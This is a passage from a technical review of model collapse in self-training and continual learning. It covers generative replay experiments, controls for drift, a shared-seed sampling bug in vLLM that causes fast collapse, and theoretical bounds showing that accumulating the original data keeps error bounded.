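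The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one lost some English with every improvement in Spanish, and the strength of the penalty only determined how much. Marek and colleagues also tried to fine-tune a range of models to a set loss on Spanish. With a weak penalty, all of them reached that loss but forgot a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models never reached it, even after 100 passes over the data.

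This limit could matter for small models, since developers train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheaper to run. It could also matter more after repeated updates, because each one uses some of the model's remaining capacity. But most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task, so they do not show how many updates a large model could take before reaching this limit.

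In one experiment, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, they sampled examples of all the earlier tasks from the current model. By the fourth task, the addition examples came from a model that had learned addition partly from generated examples. Replaying the generated examples eliminated forgetting, but the tasks were simple and had exact answers.

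### Image generators that train on their own output

Zverev and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about generative replay. They used Flowers102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Their image generators were a diffusion model and StyleGAN2, an earlier design that turns random numbers into an image in one pass. Each had a version that generated any flower and another that generated a requested kind.

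In the first stage, a generator was trained on the real photographs. It then produced as many images as the original collection contained, and the next stage continued from the same weights, training on these images alone. There was no new task or new real data, so the experiment tested only whether a generator could preserve what it had already learned.

After each stage, Zverev and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance and the optimal-transport dataset distance between the synthetic images and the real photographs. They also averaged the Fréchet distances computed separately for each kind of flower, because the embeddings of a single kind are closer to the bell curve that the measure assumes. Finally, they trained a new classifier on the synthetic images and tested it on the real ones. If a generator labels daisies as roses, the classifier learns the mistake and misclassifies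 real daisies.

| Measure | Change over the stages |
|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, overall and by kind | Rose until the images were about as far from the real flowers as CIFAR-10, a collection of animals and vehicles |
| Optimal-transport distance | Rose for the diffusion models, stayed stable for StyleGAN2 |
| Accuracy of the new classifier on real flowers | Fell almost to chance, about 1%, within a few stages |

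The match between images and their labels degraded faster than image quality. For StyleGAN2, the classifier revealed a failure that the optimal-transport distance did not detect.

Zverev and colleagues explain the damage by comparing a model that trained on real data with one that trained on a synthetic replacement. They define the bias as the average difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to real examples:

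bias = E[log *p*_synthetic(*x*) − log *p*_real(*x*)], with *x* drawn from the real data.

Suppose that half of the real flowers are red and half are white, and that the model trained on real data gives each colour a probability of 0.5. If the other model gives red 0.9 and white 0.1, the bias is −0.51. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the bias is −1.61. The variance of the log-probability also rises, from 0 to 1.21 and then to 5.28, because the model gives some real examples a high probability and others a very low one. An estimate of the model's quality from a few real examples therefore becomes less reliable as the model gets worse.

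This argument shows that a difference between synthetic and real data does harm, but not that the difference must grow, or how quickly. It therefore does not by itself support their conclusion that collapse is inevitable. They also illustrate it with a small generator that learned from 100,000 points in five clusters and then retrained ten times on its own output. Each retraining used only 5,000 points, so some of the drift comes from the smaller sample.

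Zverev and colleagues also examined two existing replay systems for images. In one, a simple classifier could tell the embeddings of real and generated images apart with at least 99.9% accuracy, even after the first task, when the generator had trained only on real images. This mismatch is not necessarily harmful, because samples can be easy to detect and still preserve an old ability. The test did not measure forgetting.

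### Why the results differ

The KL penalty keeps the new model close to the old model, while the bias that Zverev and colleagues describe depends on the distance to the real data. If the old model matches the real data well, as is roughly the case in a single update of a model trained on real text, staying close to one nearly means staying close to the other. After several updates, the old model may have drifted from the real data, and the penalty then keeps the new model close to a drifted model. Replay could nearly eliminate forgetting relative to the previous model in every round while the total drift from the original data kept growing.

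The number of rounds could therefore explain the conflict, but the experiments also differ in other ways. The flower generators had no new real data and had learned from a single collection of photographs rather than billions of tokens. Shin and colleagues argue that the generator's quality is the only limit on replay. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that a model keeps much of its earlier knowledge when replay makes up 10% of the training data, but notes that generating replay data demands more of the model than storing it.

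The chain of digit generators barely deteriorated over four rounds, whereas Shumailov and colleagues' language model got worse when it trained repeatedly on its own text. The source of the labels may matter more here than the difference between text and images. In the digit experiment, a separate solver labelled each generated image after seeing it. The flower generators had to produce an image to match a given label, and nothing corrected mismatches. Nobody has tested the effect of this difference on its own, and digits are also much easier to draw than flowers.

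The closest test of repeated replay in a modern language model is a small pilot by Cho and colleagues. They trained the smallest Qwen3 model on medical questions and then on stance classification, using one random seed. By the end, the worst-affected held-out benchmark had lost 8.8 points without replay and 12.7 with generated replay. Adding the medical task to the list of tasks to replay reduced the worst loss with generated replay to 3.7 points. With real replay, every held-out benchmark had gained at least 2.5 points. This differs from the single updates, where generated replay had looked better than real replay, but one run cannot establish a trend.

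None of these studies updates a strong language model dozens of times on new real tasks while comparing replay samples generated by the latest model, samples generated by the original model, and stored real examples. That comparison would show whether replay fails because the samples are synthetic or because the model that generates them keeps changing.

### Bounds for replay assume real examples

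Recent theory does not settle the question either. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, bound the generalisation gap, which is the expected difference between a model's loss on the true distributions of all its tasks and its loss on the training data. They assume that the developer learns *T* tasks from *n* examples each and keeps *m* randomly chosen real examples of every past task. In its simplest form, the bound is

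gap ≤ √(2*σ*² · *I* / *N*), where *N* = 1 / [(*T* − 1)/*m* + 1/*n*].

Here *σ* describes how widely the loss can vary, and *I* is the mutual information between the training examples and the final weights, which measures how much information the weights contain about those examples. *N* acts as an effective sample size.

More data for the new task cannot make up for storing few examples of the old ones. With ten tasks, 10,000 examples per task and 100 stored examples of each old task, *N* is about 11. Raising the number of new examples to a million leaves *N* at about 11, while storing 1,000 examples of each old task raises it to about 110. If *I* stays the same, the increase to 110 makes the bound about three times tighter.

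Gong and colleagues also derive a bound for each layer of the network, with an added drift term. Training adapts the layers to the stored examples, so the network's internal representations of those examples may no longer be typical of their task. The term is zero at the input, because the stored examples are random draws from the real data.

Generated samples break that assumption. They can differ from the real data before they enter the network, and the difference can grow each time a new model generates them. A bound for generative replay would need an extra term for this error and a rule for how it changes between rounds. *N* would also lose its meaning, because a developer can generate any number of samples without learning anything new about the old task. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) develops earlier bounds that relate the gap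 to the learning algorithm and the sequence of tasks. Gong and colleagues say that earlier bounds of this type are based on the dependence between the trained model and its memory buffer, and treat the network as a whole instead of layer by layer.

Even for stored examples, a small gap between performance on those examples and on the rest of an old task does not guarantee that the model remembers the task, because a model that does equally badly on both has no gap.

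## Designing an experiment that isolates the cause of drift

A model may get worse over ten rounds of training on its own text for several reasons. The text is synthetic, but the model may also have had ten times as much fine-tuning as the one it started from. Chance or the software that generated the text may also have affected the result. To find out which of these caused the drift, an experimenter has to hold the others constant or measure them separately.

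### Equal training on real text

Fine-tuning on real text can also cause forgetting, so the basic control is a second model trained on real text from the same starting weights, with the same settings and number of training steps.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran this control for one round in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. They used the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose training text is public. In each round, the current model generated a billion tokens and then continued training on them. When the models generated text without a prompt, their average score on six standard tests fell over three rounds, from 59.9 to 58.6 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the larger.

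To check whether the training settings were to blame, Nakamura and colleagues repeated the first round with a billion tokens of real text.

| Text used for one round of training | Average score, 7 billion weights | Average score, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| The model's own text | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| Real text from the original training corpus | 66.3 | 65.1 |
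| Real text from the corpus for the next training stage | 60.6 | 65.3 |

Both kinds of real text gave better averages than synthetic text, which supports the conclusion that the synthetic text caused the loss. But more training on the original corpus also lowered the larger model's average, by 0.2 points compared with 0.8 for synthetic text, so the extra training alone may account for some of the loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the larger model did worse after real text from the next stage (59.1) than after its own text (62.9). Half of the smaller model's surprising gain to 66.3 came from a single reading test.

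Nakamura and colleagues then tried to find what was wrong with the synthetic text. Its variety, measured by the average similarity between embeddings, had no consistent relationship with the test scores. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the original corpus to the smaller model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three. This is consistent with text quality being the cause, but some other change in the text could also have caused both trends.

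*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* includes the real-data control. One version of the model trains repeatedly on about 28,000 human-written biographies, while the restart and carry-over versions train on synthetic ones. However, a model that trains on the same real biographies every round may start to memorise them, whereas the synthetic versions get new text each time. Using fresh real text in every round would make the control a closer match.

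### Keeping the measurement fixed

In the carry-over version of that experiment, perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6 over five rounds, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 42% to 32%. The researchers computed each round's perplexity on that round's training data, so the apparent improvement mainly shows that the synthetic biographies became easier to predict. Perplexity on a fixed set of human biographies would have been a better check.

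Prompts also need to stay constant, since a change of prompts can look like a change in the model. So do the decoding settings, which control how software turns the model's probabilities into text, because they affect both the training data and the outputs that the evaluator measures. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, studied decoding as a cause of collapse in its own right and found that some strategies degrade models more than others.

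An experimenter who lowered the sampling temperature halfway through a run could mistake the result for the start of collapse. *Break Step* reports the share of unique four-word phrases in the output of StableLM-2-1.6B as it was repeatedly trained on its own text. The share stayed at 0.999 through five rounds at a temperature of 1, but fell from 0.991 to 0.916 in six rounds at 0.7.

Even with everything fixed, one run shows only one of many possible outcomes. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran each condition with five random seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. They warn that five is still few. With so small a sample, their method for computing 95% confidence intervals captures the true value only about 81% to 83% of the time.

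Seeds do not account for all the variation between runs. In *Break Step*, repeating a run with the same seed changed the final share of unique phrases by up to 0.017, and moving the run to a different group of computers changed that share by up to 0.07.

### Stopping too early

Guo and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models for ten rounds, with restart, on 50,000 generated passages per round. One of their measures was compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical structures. It rose to 0.47 by round 3 but fell to 0.31 by round 10, so an experiment that stopped after three rounds would have shown an improvement.

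The early rise may have occurred because training removed irregularities from the original text. To test this, the researchers started again from artificial passages with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. A rise that small is weak evidence against this explanation, but the later fall was as clear as before.

A short run can also exaggerate harm. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* measured how unevenly a model recognised the occupations of men and women. In one carry-over run, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 18.8 in two rounds, then fell to 13.5 by round 5. The smaller gap was hardly a recovery, however, because accuracy on MMLU had by then fallen to about 25%, which is no better than guessing.

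The rounds before synthetic training matter too. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) reanalyses the language-model experiment by Shumailov and colleagues to test warning signals for collapse. Its baseline is the single round that used real text, and the nine synthetic rounds are the event to detect. Five seeds show how much the baseline varies between runs. But one round can't show how much the signals would change if a model kept training on real text, and the false-alarm rate depends on that change.

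### Fifty rounds with and without inherited weights

Gu and colleagues tested whether drift passes through the data alone or also through the weights. They used OPT-125m, the same small model that Shumailov and colleagues used, and 1,000 passages of technical documentation, each 64 tokens long. In every round, the latest model continued each passage, and they trained the next model on those continuations for five epochs. The training set contained no real text. The prompts, decoding settings and evaluation encoder stayed the same for all 50 rounds.

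The researchers ran the loop once with restart and once with weight carry-over. In both runs they tracked the log-determinant, which measures how widely the outputs spread across the 384 dimensions of the embedding. Dividing the final change by 384 gives the average change per dimension, which is easier to interpret.

| | Restart | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Final change in the log-determinant | −151 | −1,537 |
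| Change per embedding dimension | −0.39 | −4.00 |
| Typical eigenvalue, compared with the start | 67% | 1.8% |

The typical eigenvalue here is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues. Eigenvalues measure squared distances, so the square root of this mean gives the outputs' spread in a typical direction, which fell to about 82% of its original value with restart and 14% with carry-over.

The final figures hide very different paths.

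| Round | Restart | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 11 | −172 | −656 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 34 | −152 | −1,323 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 36 | −147 | −1,285 |
| 42 | −152 | −2,192 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

With restart, most of the narrowing happened in the first five rounds, and the score then fluctuated without a clear trend. With carry-over, the result depends heavily on when the experiment stops. The two methods were about level at round 5, and at round 35 carry-over had lost only about twice as much as restart. Averaged over the last ten rounds, the change was −151 with restart and −1,943 with carry-over, so the final round understates the gap.

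Gu and colleagues suggest that the carry-over model first lost unlikely wording and then, from about round 20, whole kinds of output. The recovery at round 35 is hard to reconcile with a permanent loss, since the missing outputs would have had to return for one round and disappear again in the next. Some of the swings may reflect temporary changes in the model's behavior or noise in the evaluation, but this is hard to tell with only one run per method.

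The two models in the comparison also received very different amounts of training. Each round took a little over 300 training steps, so by round 50 the carry-over model had taken more than 15,000 steps from the original weights, while the restart model had taken about 300. Long training on continuations of the same 1,000 technical passages could make a small model's answers to creative prompts less varied, even if people had written all the text.

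Extra training could therefore explain part of the gap, but measuring how much requires a matching run on real data. Two more carry-over runs would help. One would train for 50 rounds on fresh real documentation, to show what prolonged training does by itself. The other would train for 50 rounds on continuations written only by the original model, to add the effect of synthetic text without the feedback loop. If the real-data run ended at −900, for example, only about −637 of the change would be left to explain, assuming the effects are additive.

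The share of unique word pairs, a cruder measure, differed much less between the methods. It fell from 0.73 to 0.33 with restart and from 0.72 to 0.25 with carry-over. The log-determinant is very sensitive to the loss of minor directions, so the tenfold gap does not mean a reader would find the carry-over model's text ten times as repetitive.

### When the sampler causes the collapse

Some language models start repeating themselves after a few rounds of training on their own output, much sooner than the theory of sampling errors predicts. *Break Step* traces one form of this fast collapse to how the software draws random numbers.

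To choose the next token, the program vLLM draws a random number *q* for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers average 1 but are often much smaller. The program then picks the token with the highest value of *p*/*q*, where *p* is the token's probability. An unlikely token can be picked if its *q* is low enough, but over many repetitions, each token is picked in proportion to its probability.

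A seed makes these draws repeatable. If an experimenter gives vLLM one seeded configuration for a whole batch of prompts, the program creates a separate random number generator for each prompt but starts them all from the same seed. Every continuation then gets the same draws at the same position. If a token's draw at that position is *x*, the chance that it wins is

exp(−*x*(1 − *p*)/*p*).

Suppose a token has a 5% probability at the tenth position of every continuation, and its draw there is 0.05. It then appears in that position in about 39% of the texts instead of 5%. Each text on its own is still a valid random sample, so no test of a single output would reveal the problem. In one batch of 800 continuations from StableLM-2-1.6B, the word "in" appeared at the same position 262 times, when about five would have been normal.

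Training on these texts makes the tokens that got low draws more probable. If the next round uses the same seed, those tokens get the same low draws and are sampled even more often. *Break Step* describes this with a simplified model in which training closes a fraction of the gap between a token's probability and its share of the texts. If that fraction is one half, the token in the example goes from 5% to 22%, 53% and 74% in three rounds. With new draws each round, gains and losses would cancel on average, but reusing the draws repeats the same random error each round and so creates a bias.

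### Four ways to set the seed

The researchers tested this by changing only the seeds. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and a simple filter kept 2,100 of the continuations. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. The table shows the share of unique four-word phrases before training and after three rounds.

| Seeds | Same draws for every prompt? | Same draws every round? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
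|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared seed, replayed | Yes | Yes | 0.981 to 0.152 | 0.983 to 0.051 |
| One shared seed, new each round | Yes | No | 0.981 to 0.955 | 0.983 to 0.981 |
| One seed per prompt, replayed | No | Yes | 0.999 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 0.999 |
| One seed per prompt, new each round | No | No | 0.999 to 0.999 | 0.999 to 1.000 |

The fast collapse required draws that were both shared and replayed. The contrast between the first and last rows also held in five other models. After three rounds, the share in each of the seven models was between 0.045 and 0.38 with a replayed shared seed and at least 0.98 with independent seeds.

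For example, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of the 800 texts examined from the original StableLM-2-1.6B. It appeared in 16 after one round, 577 after two and all 800 after three.

The model's weights and the researchers' sampling method both contributed to the collapse. When the researchers gave each prompt its own seed, the collapsed model's share of unique phrases rose from 0.15 to 0.82, but one phrase still appeared in 46% of its texts. An evaluator who reused the training seed would have overestimated how much the model itself had changed.

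Changing a shared seed every round slows the spread of repeated phrases but does not always prevent it. Over eight rounds, one phrase spread to 15% of StableLM-3B's texts, and another reached 30% of Minitron-4B's. But at a temperature of 0.7, replaying a shared seed made little difference in either StableLM model through six rounds, and both slowly lost variety whichever seeds they used. The safest choice is a separate seed for each prompt, calculated from the run, the round and the prompt's number so that others can reproduce the experiment.

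### What remained with independent seeds

Five of the eight models the researchers ran with independent seeds drifted slowly, as the theory of accumulating errors would suggest. The other three became incoherent within three rounds. Granite-3.3-2B produced jumbled words and then strings of brackets and punctuation, with long runs of symbols in 93% of its final texts. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B began producing lists of words and switching languages. After three rounds, all three still had a share of unique phrases above 0.98.

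The cause of this failure is unknown. All the models used the same prompts and training settings, which may have suited some of them badly. Training these three on real text with the same settings would show whether they break down without synthetic data.

*Break Step* also includes one run that carries weights over between rounds and uses independent seeds. In that run, StableLM-2-1.6B was almost identical to the restart version after three rounds and remained stable through round 5. Gu and colleagues also found little difference between the two methods in the first five rounds. The large gap in their experiment opened up later, so this run does not contradict it.

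Most of the seed comparisons in *Break Step* use one run per condition, with a second seed for only a few models. The tested models have at most 4 billion weights, and most runs lasted three rounds. The effect is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the results are weaker evidence of how quickly models drift once the seeds are independent.

### An affected pipeline, and results that remain unchecked

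*Break Step* reports the same seeding pattern in the code for *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed comparison of ways to combine old and new training data. That code generated text by sending 64 identical empty prompts at a time and requesting 64 samples for each, all under one seed. When *Break Step* tested the call with a small substitute model, it produced 64 different texts, each repeated 64 times, instead of 4,096 independent ones. The code also restarted the seeds from zero in every round.

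The data that Kazdan and colleagues released for Google's Gemma-2-27B contain similar duplicates. One second-round file has 12,531 entries but only 907 distinct texts. About three quarters of the entries are texts that appear 54 to 60 times each, close to the 64 copies the code would produce. The seeding pattern does not explain the other groups of duplicates, and the model might have repeated some texts under any seed. The audit does not show how much the duplicates affected the published conclusions.

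*Break Step* did not check whether other reports of fast collapse used replayed seeds, so it leaves open whether sampling software contributed to the results of Keisha and colleagues or Srivastava. Shared random draws are unlikely to explain the original experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, which used beam search, a method that normally involves no random draws. Gu and colleagues used a fixed seed for each passage. If those seeds repeated every round, their design matches the third row of the table, which was harmless for three rounds with restart. Nobody has tested that seeding rule for 50 rounds with carry-over.

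An experimenter can check for this problem without retraining a model, by measuring how often texts share their first three words. With independent seeds, at most 0.3% of the original models' texts began with the same three words as another text, compared with 6% to 9% under a shared seed for the five models compared. Some models repeat their openings more often than others, so the two batches should come from the same model.

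### A common test framework

Researchers usually write their own code for these loops, where small choices such as the seed can stay hidden. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues are developing a shared framework, collapsebench, to make experiments easier to compare and repeat. It automates data selection, training and text generation, and supports design choices from earlier studies. Experimenters specify those choices in a configuration file, so another team can see them and change one at a time.

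Minchev and colleagues used collapsebench to study continual pretraining, in which a developer keeps training a general model on large amounts of text. Accuracy fell consistently over the rounds when the synthetic share was high. Selecting and cleaning the synthetic data in a realistic way reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The published abstract gives the direction of both effects but not their size. Nakamura and colleagues also found a decline in models trained entirely on their own text.

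A common framework would make a faulty setting easier to find, but every study that used the default would share the fault. Important results would therefore still be worth repeating with independently written code.

### What small experiments can show about large models

Researchers can afford either many rounds or a large model, and rarely both.

| Experiment | Model size, in weights | Synthetic text per round | Rounds |
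|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 125 million | 1,000 passages | 50 |
| *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* | 500 million | about 28,000 biographies | 5 |
| *Break Step*, single-model runs | 1.5 to 4 billion | 2,100 texts | 3 to 8 |
| Guo and colleagues | 7 billion | 50,000 passages | 10 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 7 and 13 billion | 1 billion tokens | 3 |

Small experiments are good at showing that a mechanism exists and what triggers it. The comparison of the four seed rules does this well because only the seeds differed. Whether the size of an effect carries over to larger systems depends on its cause. For the repeatedly fitted bell curve, the loss of variance depends almost entirely on the number of rounds divided by the number of samples per round, so 50 rounds with 1,000 samples each lose about as much variance as 50,000 rounds with a million each. The error from a shared seed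 doesn't follow this rule, because extra texts receive the same draws and so don't average it out.

Fifty rounds may also be more than a large deployed model will go through, if each round is a new release that takes months to prepare. In that respect, three rounds with a billion tokens each are closer to real practice than 50 rounds with 1,000 short passages. But a short experiment can miss a late reversal like the one in compositionality, and three small losses are not enough to predict whether the fourth will be larger or smaller.

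The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied one round of large-scale training and found that text rephrased by a model did not worsen performance at foreseeable scales, while textbook-style synthetic text showed patterns that earlier research had associated with collapse. Experiments in which a model continues short passages may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a developer has a model rewrite good sources. A single round also can't show what happens when the resulting model writes the next batch of training data.

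There is little evidence so far on whether larger models resist drift better. In the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, the model with 13 billion weights lost more over three rounds than the one with 7 billion, at all three prompt lengths tested. But the larger model also trained at a higher learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Outsiders cannot run the necessary controls on most large commercial models because they lack both the weights and the original training text.

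## What keeping the original data guarantees

Many of the experiments and proofs described so far use the replace rule, but a developer who has stored the original data can keep training on it, even if no new real data arrives. Under fairly broad conditions, this stops the error from growing without limit, but it does not make the model better than the one trained on real data alone.

### Replacing the data or adding to them

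Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two rules by training small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple stories. The stories, though written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, served as the real data. In each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous training set or was added to it. The next model was trained from scratch on the result, usually for one pass.

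The table shows the loss on held-out original stories. In the growing version of "replace", the latest model generated as much text as the accumulated pool held.

| Model | First model, original data | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace | Fourth, growing replace | Tenth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | | 9.85 |
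| Same, a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 3.72 |
| Same, a fifth of the data, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | | |
| Llama 2, 125 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | | |

The smallest model's loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6. After ten models under replace, perplexity had risen to about 18, and to nearly 19,000 at the lower temperature. Loss also rose in the version of replace where the training set grew, so the larger training set does not explain why accumulate did better.

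However, the loss may have fallen under accumulate because the training set was larger. With a fifth of the data, three passes over the original stories reduced the loss to 1.99, while one pass over the accumulated pool in the fourth round reduced it only to 2.28. The first model had probably trained too little, and later ones benefited from more training steps.

Accumulate worked less well for some other models. It kept the loss roughly constant over eight rounds in a diffusion model that generates molecular shapes. In a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into short lists of numbers and reconstructs them, the loss on face photographs kept rising, though much more slowly than under replace. The generated faces lost details such as glasses, but the model could still reconstruct real photographs that included them.

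Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models. They fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights on HelpSteer2, an Nvidia collection of requests and answers, for ten rounds of about 12,500 examples each. The loss on real answers rose under replace and stayed stable under accumulate. The duplicated texts that *Break Step* found in the released data for this experiment may have exaggerated the damage under replace, but they cannot affect the mathematical results below.

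### Why the error stops growing

Linear regression shows exactly how accumulated data limit the error. Suppose that each example has *d* input numbers *x* and a label

*y* = *x* · *w*\* + noise,

where *w*\* is the true set of weights and the noise has variance *σ*². The developer fits the first model *w*₁ to *n* real examples by least squares. In every later round, the latest model labels the same *n* inputs again, with fresh noise of the same variance.

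A fit to one batch of labels recovers the weights that produced the labels, plus an error *u* caused by the noise in that batch. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers and *n* is at least *d* + 2, the expected squared size of this error is

*R* = *σ*²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1).

This is also the error of the first model. Under replace, each fit adds a new error to the previous weights, so *w_t* = *w*_{*t*−1} + *u_t*. Because these errors are uncorrelated, the expected squared error after *t* fits is *tR*.

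Under accumulate, every batch has the same inputs, so the fit to the whole pool is the average of the fits to the separate batches. The fits to the *t* − 1 older batches average to *w*_{*t*−1}, and the fit to the new batch is *w*_{*t*−1} + *u_t*. The new weights are therefore

*w_t* = [(*t* − 1)*w*_{*t*−1} + *w*_{*t*−1} + *u_t*]/*t* = *w*_{*t*−1} + *u_t*/*t*.

The new batch makes up only one part in *t* of the pool, so its error moves the weights by *u_t*/*t* and adds *R*/*t*² to the expected squared error. The total is

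*R* · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²) < *R* · *π*²/6 ≈ 1.645*R*.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove this bound and compare it with two alternatives. The table gives the error as a multiple of *R*, counting the fit to real data as the first fit.

| Number of fits | Replace | Growing replace | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
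| No limit | Unbounded | Unbounded | 1.645 |

With growing replace, fit *t* uses *t* times as many examples as the first, which reduces its new error to about *R*/*t*. But the latest model generates the whole training set, so all of its error carries over to the next model. The total error is therefore about *R*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t*), which grows slowly but without limit.

The result assumes that the true relationship is linear and each fit is unbiased. The inputs are always real, and only the labels are synthetic. *Context Collapse* allows different inputs in each round and proves that the error stays bounded in almost every run, which is a stronger guarantee than a bounded average.

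Kazdan and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-dimensional Gaussian, where the model generates whole data points. With *n* samples per round and a true variance of *σ*², the expected variance under accumulate approaches

*σ*² · sin(*π*/√*n*)/(*π*/√*n*).

With 100 samples per round, the model keeps 98.4% of the original variance however long the loop runs, compared with 37% after 100 fits when each round's data replaces the previous data. The expected squared error of its mean levels off at 1.6% of the original variance, about *π*²/6 times the first fit's error of 1%.

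Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the bound, with the same constant, to a large family of statistical models. *From Collapse to Improvement* gives a looser limit of 1 + *π*²/6, or about 2.64 times the initial error. It also proves that, with equal batches, the error eventually rises every round as it approaches its limit.

How much the error grows depends on the size of the batches. In an example from *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), with 20 real samples and 10 synthetic ones per round, the error of a Gaussian estimate rises to 1.74 times its initial value and never comes back down. The error at most doubles, whatever the batch sizes. Larger synthetic batches do less harm because they reproduce the model that generated them more accurately.

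### Training on part of the pool

Under Accumulate, the pool of data grows each round, and after 100 rounds one pass over it takes 100 times as long as in the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the developer keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of constant size. On average, only 1% of the hundredth model's sample is real data.

The experiments tested this setup on Gaussians, linear regression, kernel density estimation (estimating a smooth distribution from data points), fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 and pre-training on TinyStories. In all five cases, the loss was higher than under accumulate and lower than under replace. It usually levelled off, whereas under replace it usually kept growing.

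A Gaussian with a known variance shows why the loss levels off higher. Each fit uses only *n* of the pool's samples, so its estimated mean differs from the pool's average by an extra random amount. The next synthetic batch carries that error into the pool, but each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the last. For large *n*, the expected squared error of the mean levels off at about 2.9 times that of the first model, compared with 1.6 times when every model trains on the whole pool.

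Rare material can also come back, which it cannot do under replace. A word from the original corpus that is missing from one selection remains in the pool and may appear in the next.

### Guarantees for a wider class of models

Dey and Donoho's bound holds for a fixed number of rounds as the sample size becomes very large, so it does not establish how many samples a developer needs to keep the loop stable for more rounds. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) answer that question in *When Models Don't Collapse* for maximum-likelihood fits, which choose the weights that make the training data most probable.

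Suppose that the real data come from a model with *d* weights *w*\*, and that each round adds *n* samples from the latest model to the pool. Barzilai and Shamir prove that if

*n* ≥ *c* · (log *t* + 1)² · log²(7*dt*/*δ*),

then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

distance between *w_t* and *w*\* ≤ *C* · √(log(4*d*/*δ*)/*n*).

The constants *c* and *C* depend on the type of model but not on the number of fits *t*. The second formula does not contain *t*, so once *n* is large enough, the guaranteed accuracy is the same after 1,000 fits as after ten. The required *n* grows slowly with *t*. For a model with 1,000 weights and a 5% chance of failure, increasing *t* from ten to 1,000 raises the required *n* by a factor of about ten.

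The proof uses the same idea as the proof for linear regression. Each new batch moves the weights by roughly 1/*t* of its sampling error, so the squares of these movements have a finite sum. Barzilai and Shamir then show that the remaining terms, which arise because the model is not linear, are small if *n* satisfies the condition.

The theorem assumes that the log-probabilities change smoothly with the weights and that every weight setting gives positive probability to the same set of outputs. It also assumes that any small change in the weights near *w*\* changes the distribution enough to be detectable from data. Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks mostly satisfy these assumptions, at least approximately. The last assumption is doubtful for large networks, where changing some of the weights often has almost no effect on the output. The constant *c* could also be enormous for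 such a network, so the theorem does not give a usable sample size for a language model.

### When accumulated data still lead to collapse

An estimation method is consistent if its estimate converges to the true distribution as the amount of real data grows. Barzilai and Shamir show that a model can collapse even if the estimation method is consistent and the developer keeps all the original data.

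In the first counterexample, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also put a small probability, *α*/2, on values between 2 and 3, half of it in a spike that becomes extremely narrow as *α* grows. Raising *α* also shifts some of the remaining probability slightly away from 1, so the model fits the real data best when *α* is as large as the largest data point allows, usually around 1/(2*n*).

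The first model is therefore almost perfect. But when it generates *n* samples, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one falls between 2 and 3. The next fit can put the spike on that value and make it extremely probable by choosing a much larger *α*. A single stray sample then pulls the model far from the real distribution, even though half of the training set is still real data.

This example needs a different family of models for each sample size. In a second construction, a single family collapses at every sample size *n*, and the number of rounds this takes can grow arbitrarily slowly with *n*. For instance, it could grow in proportion to log log *n*, which is only about 3 when *n* is a billion.

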